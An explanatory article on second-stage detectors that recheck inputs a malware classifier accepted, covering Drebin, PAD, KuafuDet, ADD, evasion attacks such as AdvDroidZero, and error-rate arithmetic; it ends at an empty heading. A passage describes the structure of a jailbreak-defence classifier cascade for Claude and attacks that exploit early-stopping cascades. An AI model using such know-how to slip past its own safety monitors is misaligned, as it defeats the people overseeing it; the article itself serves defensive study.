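# Second-stage detectors that recheck inputs a classifier has accepted as benign

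## How attackers disguise malware from a trained classifier

Trained classifiers sort apps, files, emails and web pages into benign and malicious, and malware writers alter their work until a classifier labels it benign. A second-stage detector is a model meant to catch these altered inputs. A primary classifier labels every input first, and the second stage rechecks only the accepted inputs, meaning everything labelled benign, rightly or wrongly. The primary classifier's settings don't change, and the inputs it flagged as malicious stay flagged. Researchers have described this design most explicitly for Android malware.

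### From an app to a list of yes/no features

An Android app is distributed as a compressed package called an APK. The parts of the package that matter most to a detector are the manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone, and the compiled code. Some detectors run the app and record what it does. Others use static analysis, which means they inspect the package without running it (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022, *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*).

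*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a static detector that has since become a standard target for attack research. The detector collects eight kinds of text string from an Android app. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it can receive (an intent is a system message, such as notice that the phone has booted). The other four come from the code: calls to functions that require a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses.

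This gave roughly 545,000 different strings across all the apps. Each string becomes a feature with the value 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. Each app is then represented by a list of about 545,000 ones and zeros, nearly all zeros.

Drebin then learns from labelled examples with a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the flat boundary separating benign from malicious examples by the widest margin. What comes out is one weight, w, for each feature. Labelling a new app x takes only addition:

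f(x) = the sum of the weights w of every feature present in x

Drebin labels an app malicious if its score f(x) is above a threshold t, and otherwise accepts it. For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends expensive text messages, the features that contributed most to the score included a call to send a text message (weight 1.12), the permission to send one (0.84) and a request for telephone hardware (0.57). A torch app with no messaging code has none of these weights added to its score.

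The operator sets the operating point by choosing the threshold t. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Some malware scores below any sensible threshold even without being disguised. For example, Drebin did badly on the Gappusin family, whose apps mostly download other malicious apps and so contain few suspicious strings themselves.

### Counting the errors

Arp and colleagues worked with 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and reported that Drebin detected 94% of the malware while raising a false alarm on 1% of the benign apps. They measured those rates on held-out thirds of the data, averaged over ten random splits. Applied to the whole collection, purely as an illustration, the rates give these counts:

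| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign (accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps (5,560) | 5,226 true positives | 334 false negatives |
| Benign apps (123,453) | 1,235 false positives | 122,218 true negatives |

"Positive" means "labelled malicious", and "true" means the label was right. Four rates follow from the table.

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious apps that the detector catches: 5,226 of 5,560, or 94%.
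- The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it wrongly flags: 1,235 of 123,453, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 5,226 of 6,461, or 81%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.87.

Precision depends heavily on the proportion of apps that are malicious. In a market where 100 of 100,000 apps are malicious, the same detector catches 94 of them but raises 999 false alarms, so its precision drops below 9%.

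A second stage rechecks only the accepted apps, shown in the right-hand column. In this example there are 122,552 of them, of which 334, or about one in 367, are malicious.

### Evasion in feature space and in problem space

Those 334 misses are ordinary mistakes. Evasion attacks cause further misses by altering malware that the detector would otherwise have caught. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evasion as modifying an input so that a trained model gives it the label the attacker wants. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the data from which the model learns. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, focused on attacks against AI agents, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

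Evading a malware detector means altering a malicious input so that the detector labels it benign, without losing the input's function. The altered malware must still run and do its harm, whereas an altered photograph only has to look like the same photograph.

Suppose an attacker works out that changing a few of Drebin's zeros to ones would pull an app's score below the threshold. This is an attack in feature space, the space of numbers that the model takes as input. The attacker still has to build an app file whose features match the altered numbers, which is harder than it sounds. Researchers call the space of actual app files the problem space.

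Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why nobody can simply run the extraction backwards. Many different apps can share one feature list, and some lists correspond to no app at all. Nor can the attacker follow a smooth slope from features back to code, as an attacker can with the pixels of an image. What remains is a search through possible edits to the real file, and Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions on the result:

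- The attacker can make only the edits that are available, which for software often means adding material and not removing it.
- The edited app must preserve the behaviour that matters, which the attacker has to check by testing, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive routine cleaning, such as a tool that strips out code the app never runs.

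To add one particular feature to a real file, an attacker may have to insert a chunk of code that contains it, and the rest of the chunk changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They are a nuisance to the attacker, and a second model that examines all the file's features might use them as a clue.

Real attacks are still practical despite these difficulties. In a study with about 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues used code taken from other apps to evade both Drebin and a hardened version of it, and needed only minutes for each disguised app. But the difficulties are a reason to be suspicious of results from feature space alone. Berger and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that feature-space attacks on Android detectors don't represent attacks with real apps well. Their survey also records how each attack's creators checked that the edited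 apps still worked, and it lists more than a dozen attacks with no such check.

### Edit, ask, repeat

The attacks described so far require some knowledge of the detector, but a query-based attack requires very little. The attacker edits the malicious app, submits it to the detector, and uses the answer to choose the next edit. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the app or the queries run out.

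AdvDroidZero is the best-known recent example for Android. He, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting*, assumed an attacker who knows only that the detector uses static analysis. The attacker has no access to the feature list, the weights or the training data, but sees a confidence score with each answer. AdvDroidZero groups edits by meaning, so the attacker can learn about a whole group of similar edits from one answer. Its attack success rate (the share of attempted evasions that end with the malicious input accepted) was about 90% against several mainstream detectors, including Drebin. Around 15 queries were enough for most samples.

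Many of the apps disguised by AdvDroidZero may no longer work on a phone. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports a rerun of AdvDroidZero in which the tool produced an edited package for 66 apps in 100 on average, and only 28 of those packages still worked. The exact figure may be harsh because it comes from a rival. Still, a broken app that fools a detector is no threat, so a success rate that includes broken apps overstates the danger. Including them also makes tests of a defence less reliable, since a second stage might get credit for catching files that could never have done harm.

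He et al. define the attacker's task as finding the smallest set of edits that makes the detector label the app benign while preserving its malicious function. The edited app doesn't have to resemble any real benign app, so it can pass the primary classifier and still be unusual by some other measure. Second-stage detectors try to find these irregularities.

### Attackers push in one direction

Attackers evade a malware detector by getting malicious apps labelled benign, which is the only error that He and colleagues say their attacker cares about. There is no obvious reason to disguise a benign app as malware. The developer of an honest game gains nothing by making it look like a banking trojan, and an outsider cannot normally edit the developer's copy.

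Disguised malware concentrates among the inputs that the primary classifier accepts as benign. A flagged app may be a false alarm, but it is not a successful evasion, so a defender looking for evasions can ignore it. This is why second-stage detectors recheck only the accepted inputs.

The asymmetry applies to evasion but not to every attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks on spam filters in which the attacker wanted false positives. The attacker's training messages contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so that the filter would start blocking good mail. A second stage that doesn't change the primary classifier's alarms can't correct those false positives.

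### Why not harden the primary classifier?

Instead of adding a second model, a defender can improve the first. The leading method is adversarial training, in which the defender generates disguised examples during training, labels them correctly, and adds them to the ordinary data. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have remained effective, and note that it usually reduces accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation.

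Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of its features. A disguised FakeInstaller app has the features of messaging malware plus many features common in benign apps. To push its score back over the detection threshold, training has to give more weight to the messaging features or less credit to the benign ones. Drebin uses the same weights for every app, so either change affects benign apps too. Most of Drebin's false alarms were already benign apps that send text messages and read sensitive data, and the new weights would wrongly flag apps like these first.

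*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that training Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training allowed for attackers who change 10 bytes of a file, and below 90% when it allowed for 15. These figures are for identifying file types, not malware, but they show how quickly accuracy can fall as the defender prepares for stronger attacks.

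The malware evidence is more mixed. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two adversarial training recipes across seven malware classifiers. In the first month of testing, mean F1 fell by 3.1 points under one recipe and 5.6 under the other. Over the longer run, as new apps drifted away from the training data, both recipes improved the average score slightly, with gains in four of the seven classifiers. Adversarial training therefore does not always make a detector worse on ordinary inputs, but the early loss matters to operators who need to use the detector immediately.

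Another difficulty is that training a model against one kind of attack may not protect it against a different kind. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested this with two attacks. The first changed every value that the model reads by a small amount, and the second made a few edits to the program file itself. The first attack fooled models trained against the file edits every time, just as it fooled the undefended model. Training against the first attack gave no consistent protection against the file edits.

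A second stage avoids the shared-weights problem because it doesn't require retraining the primary classifier, so existing alarms stay the same. Attackers can still adapt, and one who knows about the second stage can try to fool both models at once. Vassilev and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

### An early version: KuafuDet

Rechecking the apps that a malware classifier has accepted predates the current designs. *Automated poisoning attacks and defenses in malware detection systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes KuafuDet, an Android system built around a "camouflage detector". Chen and colleagues had noticed disguise in real malware. One app that a classifier had wrongly accepted declared seven permissions it never used, and the classifier labelled it malicious once they deleted the redundant entries. The camouflage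 detector looked for such false negatives by measuring how closely an app's features matched those of hand-picked apps at the benign and malicious extremes of the classifier's scale. Chen and colleagues kept these similarity measures separate from the classifier because an attacker might know the training set. KuafuDet added suspicious apps to the training data as malware candidates, and the classifier learned from them at the next update. Chen and colleagues reported that the system raised detection accuracy by at least 15% under attack. They framed the threat as poisoning, and their defense changed the primary classifier with each retraining. Later designs such as ADD, a detector that looks for features that do not fit together, also search for suspicious acceptances but leave the primary classifier unchanged.

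## The rule that only accepted inputs are checked again

In the designs that followed KuafuDet, the second model runs whenever a new input arrives. The procedure is short:

1. Run the primary classifier. If it labels the input malicious, report that and stop.
2. If it labels the input benign, compute a second score that measures how suspicious the input is in some other way.
3. Flag the input if the second score exceeds a threshold, and accept it otherwise.

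In *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems*, He, Cavallaro and Ji (2025) designed ADD to recheck only the apps that the primary classifier has labelled benign. They chose this design because attackers only want malware labelled benign, and because using a separate model doesn't affect how well the primary classifier detects ordinary malware.

The rule is older than ADD. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, wrote it down for a pair of Android models. Their malware detector f labels an app z as 1 (malicious) or 0 (benign), and their "adversary detector" g gives the app a score, which they compare with a threshold τ:

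| | f(z) = 1 | f(z) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| g(z) ≤ τ | malicious | benign |
| g(z) > τ | malicious | not sure |

PAD computes g for every app, but g does not affect the result when f(z) = 1. The procedure above skips g for those apps, which gives the same results with less computation.

### The overlap of two benign regions

The two stages together act as a single classifier. The primary classifier accepts one set of inputs, B₁. The second model accepts another set, B₂, which contains the inputs it scores at or below the threshold. The combined classifier accepts only inputs in both sets and flags the rest.

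An app that the primary classifier flags is outside B₁, so it is also outside the overlap of B₁ and B₂, wherever B₂ lies. Adding the second stage therefore preserves all of the primary classifier's detections and all of its false alarms. If Drebin wrongly flags a benign messaging app, even a perfect second stage can't clear it.

Adding the second stage can't make it easier for a given malicious file to get through, because the overlap lies within B₁. Nor can it give an attacker with a fixed set of possible edits more ways to succeed, because any edited version that passes both stages would also have passed the primary classifier alone. This holds even if changes in feedback alter the attacker's search. The guarantee is weak, though, because it also holds when the second model accepts everything, in which case the overlap is B₁ and the defender gains nothing.

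The guarantee also depends on leaving the primary classifier unchanged. An operator who raises the primary's threshold to reduce false alarms, trusting the second stage to catch what the primary then misses, enlarges B₁ and may lose detections. PAD changes the primary too, since Li and colleagues train both models together and harden them against attacks, so an operator who installs PAD does not keep the old classifier's alarms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) compared PAD with an undefended neural network on about 23,000 Android apps, half of them malicious. The undefended network wrongly flagged 3.13% of benign apps, while PAD's malware detector wrongly flagged 7.86%, before counting any alarms from the second stage. PAD's detector also missed less malware, so the change may be worthwhile.

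### TNIR and FNIR

On ordinary data, the second stage can do two things to the results. It can wrongly flag benign inputs that the primary classifier had correctly accepted, and it can catch malicious inputs that the primary had missed. He, Cavallaro and Ji define a rate for each:

- The true negative influence rate (TNIR) is the number of correctly accepted benign inputs that the second stage flags, divided by the number of correctly accepted benign inputs.
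- The false negative influence rate (FNIR) is the number of wrongly accepted malicious inputs that the second stage flags, divided by the number of wrongly accepted malicious inputs.

A good second stage has a low TNIR and a high FNIR. He, Cavallaro and Ji prefer these rates to measures such as F1 because F1 also depends on the primary classifier's alarms, which the second stage can't affect.

The rates combine easily with those of the primary classifier. A benign input can end up flagged in two ways: the primary flags it, or the primary accepts it and the second stage then flags it. The same is true of a malicious input. So:

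combined false positive rate = FPR + (1 − FPR) × TNIR

combined recall = recall + (1 − recall) × FNIR

Drebin had a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 94%. Suppose a second stage has a TNIR of 1% and an FNIR of 50%. The combined false positive rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%, and the combined recall is 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 97%. Even a TNIR of 1% almost doubles the false alarms, because nearly every benign app reaches the second stage. Recall rises by only three points, despite the FNIR of 50%, because Drebin missed only 6% of the malware.

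Some second stages do much worse than this. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested one that looks for unusual activity inside the primary neural network. When they counted every flagged app as malicious, the false positive rate rose from 3.13% to 5.53%, while the share of malware missed stayed at 2.13%. If the primary network was the same in both tests, the TNIR was about 2.5% and the FNIR was zero.

FNIR computed on ordinary test data doesn't measure protection against evasion. He, Cavallaro and Ji distinguish three kinds of accepted input: benign apps, ordinary malware that the primary classifier missed, and malware that an attacker has disguised. Ordinary test data contains only the first two. To measure protection against the third, researchers have to attack the primary classifier and count how many of the successful evasions the second stage catches. If it catches a share c of them and the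 attacker doesn't try to evade it, the attack success rate falls to (1 − c) times its previous value. In such a test, the second stage with an FNIR of zero caught only 8.25% of disguised apps.

### "Believe the positive"

Doctors often have to combine two imperfect tests. One way is to diagnose the disease if either test is positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "OR" or "believe the positive" rule. Once the first test is positive, the second can't change the diagnosis, so a clinic can save effort by giving the second test only to people who tested negative. A second-stage detector follows the same rule when it rechecks only the apps that the first classifier accepted as benign.

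Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, work out the accuracy of the combination. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is

sensitivity₁ + (1 − sensitivity₁) × sensitivity₂

and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is specificity₁ × specificity₂. The combination never has lower sensitivity than either test, and never has higher specificity.

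The formula for sensitivity looks like the one for combined recall, but Böttcher and colleagues use the second test's accuracy on everybody. This is valid only if the two tests make their mistakes independently among people with the same disease status. FNIR and TNIR don't require this assumption because they measure the second stage on the inputs that reach it.

An example from Fanshawe and colleagues shows how much the two approaches can differ. They analysed a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first round found 9 of 10 cancers. If the rounds had been independent, the two together should have found 99% of cancers. Instead, the second round missed the same patient and gave 48 new false positives among the 1,299 people without cancer. In the terms used here, it had an FNIR of zero and a TNIR of 48 in 1,170, or 4.1%. Ten cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity well,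 but a defender who uses a second model's recall on all malware as the FNIR in the formula could make the same mistake of assuming independence.

Sometimes a defender knows only how often each model flags benign inputs on its own. In that case, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, a bound that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* credits to Pepe. If the primary model flags 1% of benign inputs and the second model would flag 5% on its own, the combination flags at most 6%.

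### Block it or send it for review

Once the procedure flags an input, the operator has to decide what to do with it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi name two options. Conservative handling labels the input malicious, as ADD does. Deferred handling sends it for further analysis, which is what "not sure" means in PAD.

The choice makes a large difference to the reported error rates. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested a version of PAD's second stage without the hardening against attacks. Under conservative handling, the system wrongly flagged 10.63% of benign apps. Under deferred handling the figure was 3.24%, but the system had set aside 5.11% of all the apps, which no longer counted as either right or wrong. Somebody still has to examine those apps. If the reviewer wrongly condemns a share r of the benign ones, the final false positive rate is

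FPR + (1 − FPR) × TNIR × r

Conservative handling is the case where r = 1. A good reviewer makes r small, but review takes staff time and causes delay. Deferral protects users only if the operator holds the input back until the review ends. An app store can do this with a new app more easily than a web filter can with a page that someone is waiting to read.

Deferral can make a defence look worse as well as better. In one of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, the attack targeted only the primary classifier, and PAD's second stage flagged 96.68% of the disguised apps. The attack success rate was 3.32% under conservative handling, which counted the flagged apps as caught. It was 100% under deferred handling, which excluded them and left only the apps that had got through.

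*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses deferral slightly differently, to classify alarms in water networks. A fast model judges whether an alarm reflects a cyberattack, a physical fault, a normal change in operation or a broken sensor. The last two verdicts are benign, and they stand only if a hand-written set of rules gives the same answer. A slower language model reviews everything else. Mu and colleagues chose this arrangement because the most serious mistake is dismissing a real attack or fault as harmless. It reduced the number of cases sent to the reviewer by 35% to 38% without lowering overall accuracy scores. As in PAD, a benign verdict needs two models to agree, but in HydroJEV the reviewer also examines the fast model's attack verdicts and can overturn them.

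### Other ways to arrange two models

Rechecking accepted inputs is one of several ways to combine a primary classifier with a second model. The table compares four of them, with each model's settings held fixed.

| Arrangement | Can catch malware the primary accepts? | Can lose a detection? | Can remove a false alarm? | Inputs the second model must score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck accepted inputs | Yes | No | No | Accepted inputs |
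| Front filter that can only flag | Yes | No | No | All |
| Average of the two scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Recheck flagged inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Flagged inputs |

A filter in front of the primary classifier gives the same labels as a second stage behind it, provided that the filter can only flag inputs and the primary sees the rest. HagDe, another detector of disguised malware, works as a front filter. The filter scores some inputs that the primary would have flagged anyway, but there are usually few of these. A filter that can also clear inputs is more dangerous, because it may clear malware that the primary would have caught. A filter that alters inputs is also more dangerous. He, Cavallaro and Ji mention the defence MalPurifier, which tries to remove the disguise from an app. If such a tool damages the evidence instead, the primary classifier may accept an app that it would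 otherwise have flagged.

Averaging the two models' scores removes the guarantee that any app the primary flags stays flagged. Suppose that positive scores mean malicious, the models have equal weight, and an app is flagged if its average is above zero. An app that scores +2 on the primary and −3 on the second model averages −0.5, so the system accepts it, although the primary alone would have flagged it. Averaging can correct false alarms in the same way, which is why it often improves overall accuracy. But it also lets an attacker offset a high score from one model with a very low score from the other, whereas under the second-stage rule the attacker has to get below both thresholds.

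The last arrangement in the table is common where the second model needs a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic uses it to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get dangerous information out of a language model. In one version, a small classifier screens every exchange between a user and Claude and sends about 10% of the traffic to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision.

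The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses as much compute as 33 runs of the large classifier, and the second stage adds 10 more, for a total of 43. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the compute. Running the large classifier on every exchange would take 100 runs. Rechecking the accepted 90% would take the equivalent of 33 + 90 = 123 runs, which is more than using the large classifier alone.

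Malware detection has the same imbalance. In the Drebin illustration, the primary classifier flagged 5% of the apps and accepted 95%. Böttcher and colleagues calculate that, if a first test is right 95% of the time on both sick and healthy people, retesting the positives takes fewer tests than retesting the negatives whenever less than half the population is ill. Malware is normally much rarer than that. A second stage that rechecks accepted inputs therefore has to use little enough compute to run on almost every app.

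A cascade that escalates only flagged inputs can't catch an attack that the first stage accepted. Its recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of escalated malicious inputs that the second stage catches. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second model is. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly warn that when a first medical test misses a disease, the patient never gets the better second test.

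Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by making the first stage very sensitive. A false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't refuse the user's request, so they could set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attack examples from their internal tests. Their final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple model that reads Claude's internal activity and adds almost no computing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then averages the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier. About 1,700 hours of attempts to break this version revealed one serious vulnerability, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. However, this order doesn't suit a defender whose existing malware classifier accepts disguised apps, because it would never send those apps to the second stage.

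Fanshawe and colleagues describe a compromise called "believe the extreme", in which only people with an unclear first result take the second test. For malware, that would mean rechecking apps that score close to the primary classifier's threshold. This would take less work than rechecking every accepted app, but an attacker could avoid the second stage by lowering the first score further.

### When a cascade is weaker than its best model

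Adding a model can also make a system less accurate. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, published in May 2026, study cascades in which a cheap language model answers first. A decision module then either returns that answer or passes the question to a stronger model. For two models, their argument comes down to one equation:

cascade error − strong model's error = P(stop early) × (cheap model's error − strong model's error)

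The two error rates on the right cover only the questions that stop early. If the strong model would have done better on those questions, the cascade is less accurate than the strong model alone, even without an attack. Attackers can widen the gap by making more questions stop early or by making the first model do worse on the ones that do. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%.

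The argument applies directly to a cascade that escalates only flagged inputs. Such a cascade stops after the first model if that model labels the input harmless, which is the result an attacker wants.

In the second-stage design, the process stops early only when the primary classifier labels an input malicious, so an attacker who causes an early stop gets the input flagged. If the input is malware, that label is correct and the second model can't improve on it. The assumption that the second model does better on inputs that stop early therefore fails for malware, and the pair never misses more malware than either model would alone.

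The assumption does hold for benign inputs. Every benign input that stops early is a false alarm, and the second model might have accepted it. The pair raises at least as many false alarms as either model alone, so its overall accuracy can be lower than the better model's. Sun and colleagues also assume that later models are generally more capable, which needn't be true here. ADD's second model is specialized for detecting disguised malware, and nobody proposes replacing the primary classifier with it.

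Sun and colleagues also consider an attack that raises the defender's costs by forcing questions through to the expensive model. This attack would add little to the cost of a second stage that rechecks accepted inputs, because that stage already scores nearly every input.

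## ADD, a detector that looks for features that do not fit together

ADD flags accepted apps whose features fit together badly. He, Cavallaro and Ji designed it for attacks on real app files. Edits to a real file can make its feature list very different from the original malware's, whereas many earlier defences assume only slight changes. Because it is hard to anticipate every disguise, the researchers looked for what the attacks have in common.

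### Two premises and a music app

The first premise is that only some of the features that a classifier reads can be changed without breaking the app. These features are changeable, and the rest are fixed ("perturbable" and "imperturbable" in the ADD paper). Permission requests, for example, are changeable because an app can request permissions that it never uses.

The second premise is that attackers want to succeed quickly, so they alter whichever features lower the malware score most. He, Cavallaro and Ji argue that these are unlikely to be the features that best suit the app. The altered features will then tend not to fit with the ones the attacker couldn't alter.

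The paper's example is spyware that eavesdrops on meetings while posing as a music app like YouTube Music. Its request for microphone access, its audio-processing functions and its name all fit a music app. To get past the classifier, the attacker adds requests for GPS location and the camera. These requests can make the app look safer because a classifier like Drebin can give a negative weight to a permission that was common among benign training apps. The classifier accepts the app, although the new permissions don't fit with the audio functions or the name.

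The example is slightly oversimplified. Some benign music apps also request odd permissions, so a detector can only use a mismatch if it is worse than those normally found in benign apps. An edit can also be both effective and plausible. If a Bluetooth request happened to lower the malware score, the attacker could add one and it would still suit a music app. So the second premise can only be a claim about what usually happens, and He, Cavallaro and Ji don't test it separately from the rest of ADD.

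*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that shares three authors with the ADD paper, gives some support for this idea. It finds that current query-based attacks only insert harmless-looking features and leave the malicious ones in place. An app disguised this way mixes features from two unrelated sources, so one would expect them to clash. The survey also reports that tools for detecting concept drift catch a large share of disguised malware, probably because the edits move apps away from the classifier's training data. Disguised apps therefore do tend to look unusual, but a drift detector responds to unusual inputs of any kind, so this is weaker evidence for a clash between changeable and fixed features in particular.

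He, Mao and colleagues also suggest that attackers could improve by altering the malicious features as well as adding benign ones. The added features would then conflict less with the malicious ones.

### Sorting features with two near-empty apps

To look for a clash, ADD first needs to know which features are changeable. An expert could in principle work this out from Android's rules, but these classifiers typically have more than 10,000 features. He, Cavallaro and Ji find the changeable ones by experiment:

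1. Take a nearly empty app and extract its features.
2. Apply one edit from a list of function-preserving edits, then extract the features again.
3. Mark every feature that differs as changeable.
4. Repeat with each of the other edits, and then go through the whole list again with a second nearly empty app.

Any feature that never changes counts as fixed.

Both apps are unmodified templates from Android Studio, the standard program for writing Android apps. One has no activities (screens that the user can interact with), and the other has a single blank one. The apps need to be nearly empty because the experiment can't detect an edit that adds something already there. If an app already requested internet access, the feature for that request would be 1 both before and after the edit, and the experiment would wrongly count the feature as fixed. The template with no activities has the fewest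 features already present, but some edits only work on an app that has an activity, so He, Cavallaro and Ji added the second template.

The experiment on Drebin used only the 10,000 features most useful to a linear support vector machine. It treated 226 of these, about one in 44, as features an attacker could change, and the other 9,774 as fixed.

The count depends on the list of edits, though. He, Cavallaro and Ji took their list from AdvDroidZero, a query-based attack that two of them helped create and that they also use to test ADD. The list covers changes to both the manifest and the compiled code. An attacker with a different list might be able to change more features. Inserting code from other apps, for example, could change some that the experiment marked as fixed.

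Near-empty apps also can't show which features an attacker could hide. Suppose an edit encrypts a suspicious web address inside a piece of malware. The malware still works, but Drebin may no longer find the address, so the feature drops from 1 to 0. The templates contain no suspicious addresses, so the same edit would change nothing in them, and the address would count as fixed. He, Cavallaro and Ji reason that an edit which preserves an app's function won't affect its existing features. This is true of edits that only add material, but not of obfuscation, which disguises code without changing what it does. He, Mao and colleagues list obfuscation as the usual attack on feature extraction, and their survey adds that recent attacks have broken function-call features that many defences assumed to be robust.

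Some classifiers' features can't be sorted this way. Drebin's yes/no features can, because an edit either flips a feature or leaves it alone. MaMadroid, another Android malware detector, computes numerical features from the pattern of calls between an app's functions. One added call can shift several of those numbers together, so ADD can't use MaMadroid's features directly. To protect MaMadroid, He, Cavallaro and Ji trained ADD on Drebin's features and used it as MaMadroid's second stage.

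### From two lists to one distance

ADD can't compare a list of 226 features with a list of 9,774 directly, so it uses two encoders. These are small neural networks that shorten a list in steps, through layers of decreasing size. One encoder reads only the changeable features and produces 32 numbers, u₁ to u₃₂. The other reads only the fixed features and produces another 32, v₁ to v₃₂. The incompatibility score of an app x is the straight-line distance between the two results:

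D(x) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u₃₂ − v₃₂)²]

ADD flags an accepted app if D(x) is above a threshold T, which the defender sets in advance using ordinary benign and malicious apps.

In an invented example that uses two numbers instead of 32, the encoder for fixed features places the spyware's audio functions at the point (1, 4). Before the attack, the encoder for changeable features places the app's permissions at (1.2, 3.9), about 0.2 away. Adding the GPS and camera permissions moves the second point to (4, 0), which is 5 away from the first. With a threshold of 1, ADD would flag the app.

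If the features are sorted correctly, the attacker's edits can't move the point for the fixed features from (1, 4). The attacker therefore has to find changeable features that fool the primary classifier and whose own point is within distance T of (1, 4). A detector that read all 10,000 features through a single network would not impose this constraint, because the changeable features could offset the evidence from the fixed ones in any way the network had learned.

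A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups of features clash. The encoders learn whatever arrangement gives benign apps low scores and malware high ones. They could do this by placing nearly all sets of changeable features at about the same point, and placing fixed features far from that point when they look malicious. The score would then be an ordinary malware score based on the fixed features alone. ADD might still be a good second stage, since the attacker couldn't edit those features, but its success wouldn't come from detecting mismatches like the one in the music app. Comparing ADD with a plain classifier trained on the 9,774 fixed features would help to separate the two explanations, but He, Cavallaro and Ji don't report this comparison.

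### Practice disguises

The encoders need examples of disguised malware to learn from, but He, Cavallaro and Ji assume that the defender has none and doesn't know how the attacker chooses which edits to make. They assume the defender does know which edits Android allows and everything about the primary classifier, including its training data.

The defender could run a known attack to make samples, but this is slow. AdvDroidZero needs about ten minutes to be sure of producing one disguised app. The dataset contains 15,778 malicious apps, and one experiment used about 60% of the data for training. Disguising that share of the malicious apps one after another would take more than two months.

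ADD uses substitutes that are quicker to make, which He, Cavallaro and Ji call pseudo-adversarial malware. The procedure randomly changes some of the changeable features in a malicious training app's feature list, then runs the primary classifier on the altered list. If the classifier labels the list benign, the procedure keeps it as a training example. If not, it tries another random change, up to a set number of attempts. Each attempt is very quick because nobody has to build or test an app. Trying every possibility would still be infeasible, since 226 yes/no features can combine in about 10⁶⁸ ways.

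These examples differ from real disguised apps in two respects. Some of the altered lists may not correspond to any app that could be built. The changes are also random, whereas the second premise is about attackers who pick the most damaging features. He, Cavallaro and Ji acknowledge that random sampling won't cover every disguise, but defend it by pointing to other areas where random methods work well, such as random walks on graphs. A random jumble of permissions may also be easier to recognise than a small set of well-chosen ones. Good scores on the practice examples would not rule this out, so the detector has to be tested on real attacks.

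### The three parts of the loss

ADD is trained to minimize a loss that has one term for each kind of accepted app: benign apps, missed malware and disguised malware. In the formulas below, b is a benign training app, m is an ordinary malicious one and p is a pseudo-adversarial one.

| Purpose | Quantity to average over the training examples | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep benign scores low | D(b) | Every benign app scores 0 |
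| Put malware above benign apps | max(D(b) − D(m) + 1, 0) | m scores at least 1 more than b |
| Put disguised malware above ordinary malware | max(D(m) − D(p) + 1, 0) | p scores at least 1 more than m |

The last row gives the formula that matches the stated aim. The printed formula is different, as explained below.

The second and third terms compare apps in pairs. Training pairs each benign app with a randomly drawn malicious app, and each malicious app with a pseudo-adversarial one. The 1 in each formula is a margin, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once its scores are in the right order and at least 1 apart. He, Cavallaro and Ji give the three terms equal weight.

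The first term would be useless alone, because the encoders could minimize it by mapping every feature list to the same point, which would give every app, benign or malicious, a score of 0. The other two terms would then each equal 1, for a total loss of 2. To reduce this loss, the encoders have to separate malware from benign apps. All three terms reach zero when benign apps score 0, ordinary malware scores 1 and pseudo-adversarial malware scores 2.

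The second term uses no disguised apps and trains ADD as a general malware detector. ADD may therefore catch a disguised app because the app's features do not fit together, or just because the app still has enough in common with other malware for a differently trained model to detect it.

### The sign error

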